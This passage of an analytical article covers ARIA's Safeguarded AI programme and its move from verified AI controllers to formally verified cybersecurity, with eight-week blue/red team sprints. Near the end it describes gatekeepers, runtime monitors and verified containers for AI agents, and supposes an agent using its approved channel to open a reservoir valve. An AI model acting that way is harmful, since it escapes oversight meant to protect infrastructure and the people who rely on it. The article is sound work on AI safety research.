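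Before the new thesis appeared, Dalrymple stepped back to become the programme's technical advisor, and Ammann succeeded him as director. She had been the programme's technical specialist since before it began, and ARIA said she had effectively been running it alongside him. ARIA listed her as director in October 2026. In early December its team list no longer included her, with no reason given, though ARIA still displayed the announcement of her appointment.

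| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Languages and a platform for world models, specifications and proof checking | Wider scope and £18 million more |
| Machine learning | A non-profit receives £18 million to train verifiable controllers | Cancelled |
| Applications | An organisation uses a verified AI in production, in a field such as energy | Second phase of physical applications dropped; eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million |

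### The new thesis

Dalrymple's successor begins her argument with how fast AI writes code. She cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists without human help. The test's designers estimated that human engineers would need 2 to 17 weeks. Proving code correct has been far slower. According to ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, or some 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, proving the biologists' toolkit correct would take one person about 46 years.

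Most of the tooling is therefore now for AI agents rather than human mathematicians. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational database, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which came to support much of the world's record-keeping. In her design, models, specifications and proofs sit in one large store. Each agent works on its own copy, and the store can reject a change without a valid proof. If two agents make contradictory changes, the store identifies the rule they broke, whereas ordinary version control would only show two lines of text that differ.

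People remain responsible for the specifications and assumptions. Some of the tooling teams are to build interfaces that point auditors to doubtful places, for example by showing edge cases and hidden assumptions. For Ammann, success means that a small human team can steer and audit the work of a much larger fleet of agents.

Ammann also wants social scientists to study how a proof can be useful to someone who did not produce it. A regulator who receives a certificate for a medical device needs good reason to believe that it covers that device and not a different version, but the manufacturer may not want to reveal the design. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but Ammann notes that they need further work to fit this purpose. The original plan also depended on making proofs useful to others,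 since rivals would have had to check each other's certificates.

### Eight projects in eight-week sprints

ARIA published the cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026. It offered £20 million and expected to fund three to six "blue teams", which build software and prove it secure, and one "red team", which tries to break their software. ARIA later announced eight projects with a total of £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each.

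The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices, and the aim is production-grade software and hardware. Targets suggested in the call included the outer defences of infrastructure networks, the software that runs trained AI models, and the proof checkers themselves. Dalrymple's favourite in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall. He pointed out that power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to communicate over dedicated wires, and that many of those connections now run over the internet.

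Each blue team works in eight-week cycles. For six weeks it builds a component and proves that the component meets a declared specification. The red team, which can watch this work throughout, then attacks for a week and writes a report with reproducible evidence of any successful attack. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees on a new target with ARIA. Under the call, work was to start on 1 September 2026 and end by November 2027, enough time for eight cycles. A team typically has two to four people and may spend up to £200,000 on computing in each cycle.

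According to the call, a specification may be incomplete, the threat model (the list of attacks the designers considered) may omit some attacks, and assumptions in the trusted base may fail in use. Researchers found the bugs in verified servers and compilers in these same areas. However, a week gives an attacker little time. Nobody found the gap between the two proofs about Wi-Fi security for twelve years, though AI may now speed up the search for both attackers and defenders.

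SOTA Letters' essay *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which gives ARIA's position, considers whether formal methods are ready for an effort on the scale of the Y2K software repairs. ARIA has kept its funding call open for further teams, with awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. Innovate UK Business Connect lists 31 October 2026 as the deadline for the autumn round and 30 November as the date for notifying applicants. ARIA expects to fund only a small number of teams and may fund none in a given round.

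### Would anybody choose a verified AI?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises an objection that applies to both the old plan and the new one. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he broadly favours using AI to write verified software. But he doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of general-purpose AI, because explicit software will not beat machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. People will keep using unverified systems for those tasks, and someone has to deal with the risks. He also doubts that anyone can keep AI as a mere tool. Once a company releases a question-answering tool, a user can ask it which action would be best, feed the answer to a robot, and repeat.

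Dalrymple expected this kind of complaint, and his original design partly answers it. The controller could still be a neural network and so keep the strengths of machine learning, though a cautious world model would somewhat reduce its performance.

He also replied that verified AI would compete in areas where unverified AI isn't accepted. He hoped it would open up commercial uses in which reliability matters, "beyond entertainment, media, advertising, and sales". Ammann similarly argues that a guarantee would allow AI to act in fields where a person now has to oversee every step.

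Suppose an uncertified AI could save a grid operator £100 million a year, and a certified one £60 million because it has to be more cautious. An operator with a free choice would take the uncertified one. But if a regulator requires an engineer to approve each of the uncertified AI's actions, and the engineers can get through only a fifth of them, its savings might shrink in proportion to £20 million, making the certified AI the better choice. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much unverified AI regulators, insurers and customers will tolerate. If they grow used to it, as people do with many new technologies, the certified system loses its advantage.

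Dalrymple had planned to settle the question by experiment, first in simulation and then in an organisation's daily operations. ARIA cancelled both tests, so the programme will probably end without an answer.

The objection is much weaker in cybersecurity, because a verified firewall competes with an ordinary firewall rather than a chatbot. Buyers give up little if it runs about as fast. The obstacle has been the cost of the proofs, which general-purpose AI helps reduce. Language models can already write verified programs for many of the short specifications in the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, which ARIA cites. Adoption is still uncertain, because operators have to replace something that works and someone has to update the proofs whenever the software changes. ARIA calls adoption by such operators the programme's "ultimate test of success".

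Hatfield-Dodds's wider point still holds. A verified firewall makes the water company safer from a hostile AI, but it doesn't make the AI less hostile, and a user with a powerful chatbot and a robot can ignore it.

### What moving to software does to the world model

ARIA's reasons for the change concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement. It did not say that modelling the physical world had proved too hard. A programme short of time would move to an easier domain whether the harder one was impossible or just slow, so the change only weakly supports critics of physical world models, such as Andrew Dickson. It does show where ARIA now expects results by 2027.

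Software is easier because the model can allow for every possible input. If the water tank's model allowed any inflow at all, every plan would fail, because the tank can't turn water away. A firewall receives packets, which are strings of bits. If packets are at most 1,500 bytes long, there are about 2^12,000 possible ones, and a proof can cover them all because the firewall can reject any packet it doesn't recognise. ARIA argues similarly in its call that an attack over a network can only send bits to code that runs on hardware, so the ways in are "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable".

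ARIA makes this claim only "in principle", and considerable practical obstacles remain. Processor manuals are prose documents, hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that emerge when two manufacturers interpret them differently. Researchers are still working out how to describe exactly what happens when several processor cores share a memory. ARIA also restricts its claim to what it calls "pure cyber". This excludes tricking employees, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers' software, and physical side channels, which leak information through effects such as a chip's power consumption.

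ARIA estimates that pure cyber makes up 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, which the European Commission put at £5 trillion worldwide for 2020. The claim that a robust defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year is based on these figures. But the calculation assumes that attackers who could no longer exploit the code would give up, when many would presumably target employees instead.

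The new projects also verify something different. A gatekeeper checks an AI's actions before they are carried out. In most of the new projects, a checker confirms a proof about a program the AI has written, and nothing constrains what the AI does next. The projects on containing AI agents are closest to the original idea. A verified container could guarantee that an agent's messages leave only through one approved channel, and the proof would need a model of the computer but not of the outside world. It would not show that the messages sent through that channel are harmless. If the agent used the channel to open a reservoir's valve, showing that this was safe would still require a model of the reservoir.

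ARIA says it still believes in the vision, and the new thesis keeps physical systems as a later aim. Ammann describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify together, and she lists energy, transport and medical devices among the fields that could use them. The financial target has hardly changed. In the 2024 plan, ARIA sought a use worth billions of pounds in total, and it now seeks uses worth hundreds of millions a year.

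The programme is now short of time. The cybersecurity projects run until November 2027, a month before the programme is due to end. The nine applications teams from 2025 finish on their original schedules, and ARIA has considered extensions only for a few that made exceptional progress. Ammann left open whether to hold another applications call in 2027, and she expects the most important uses of the tools to come from other people after the programme ends.
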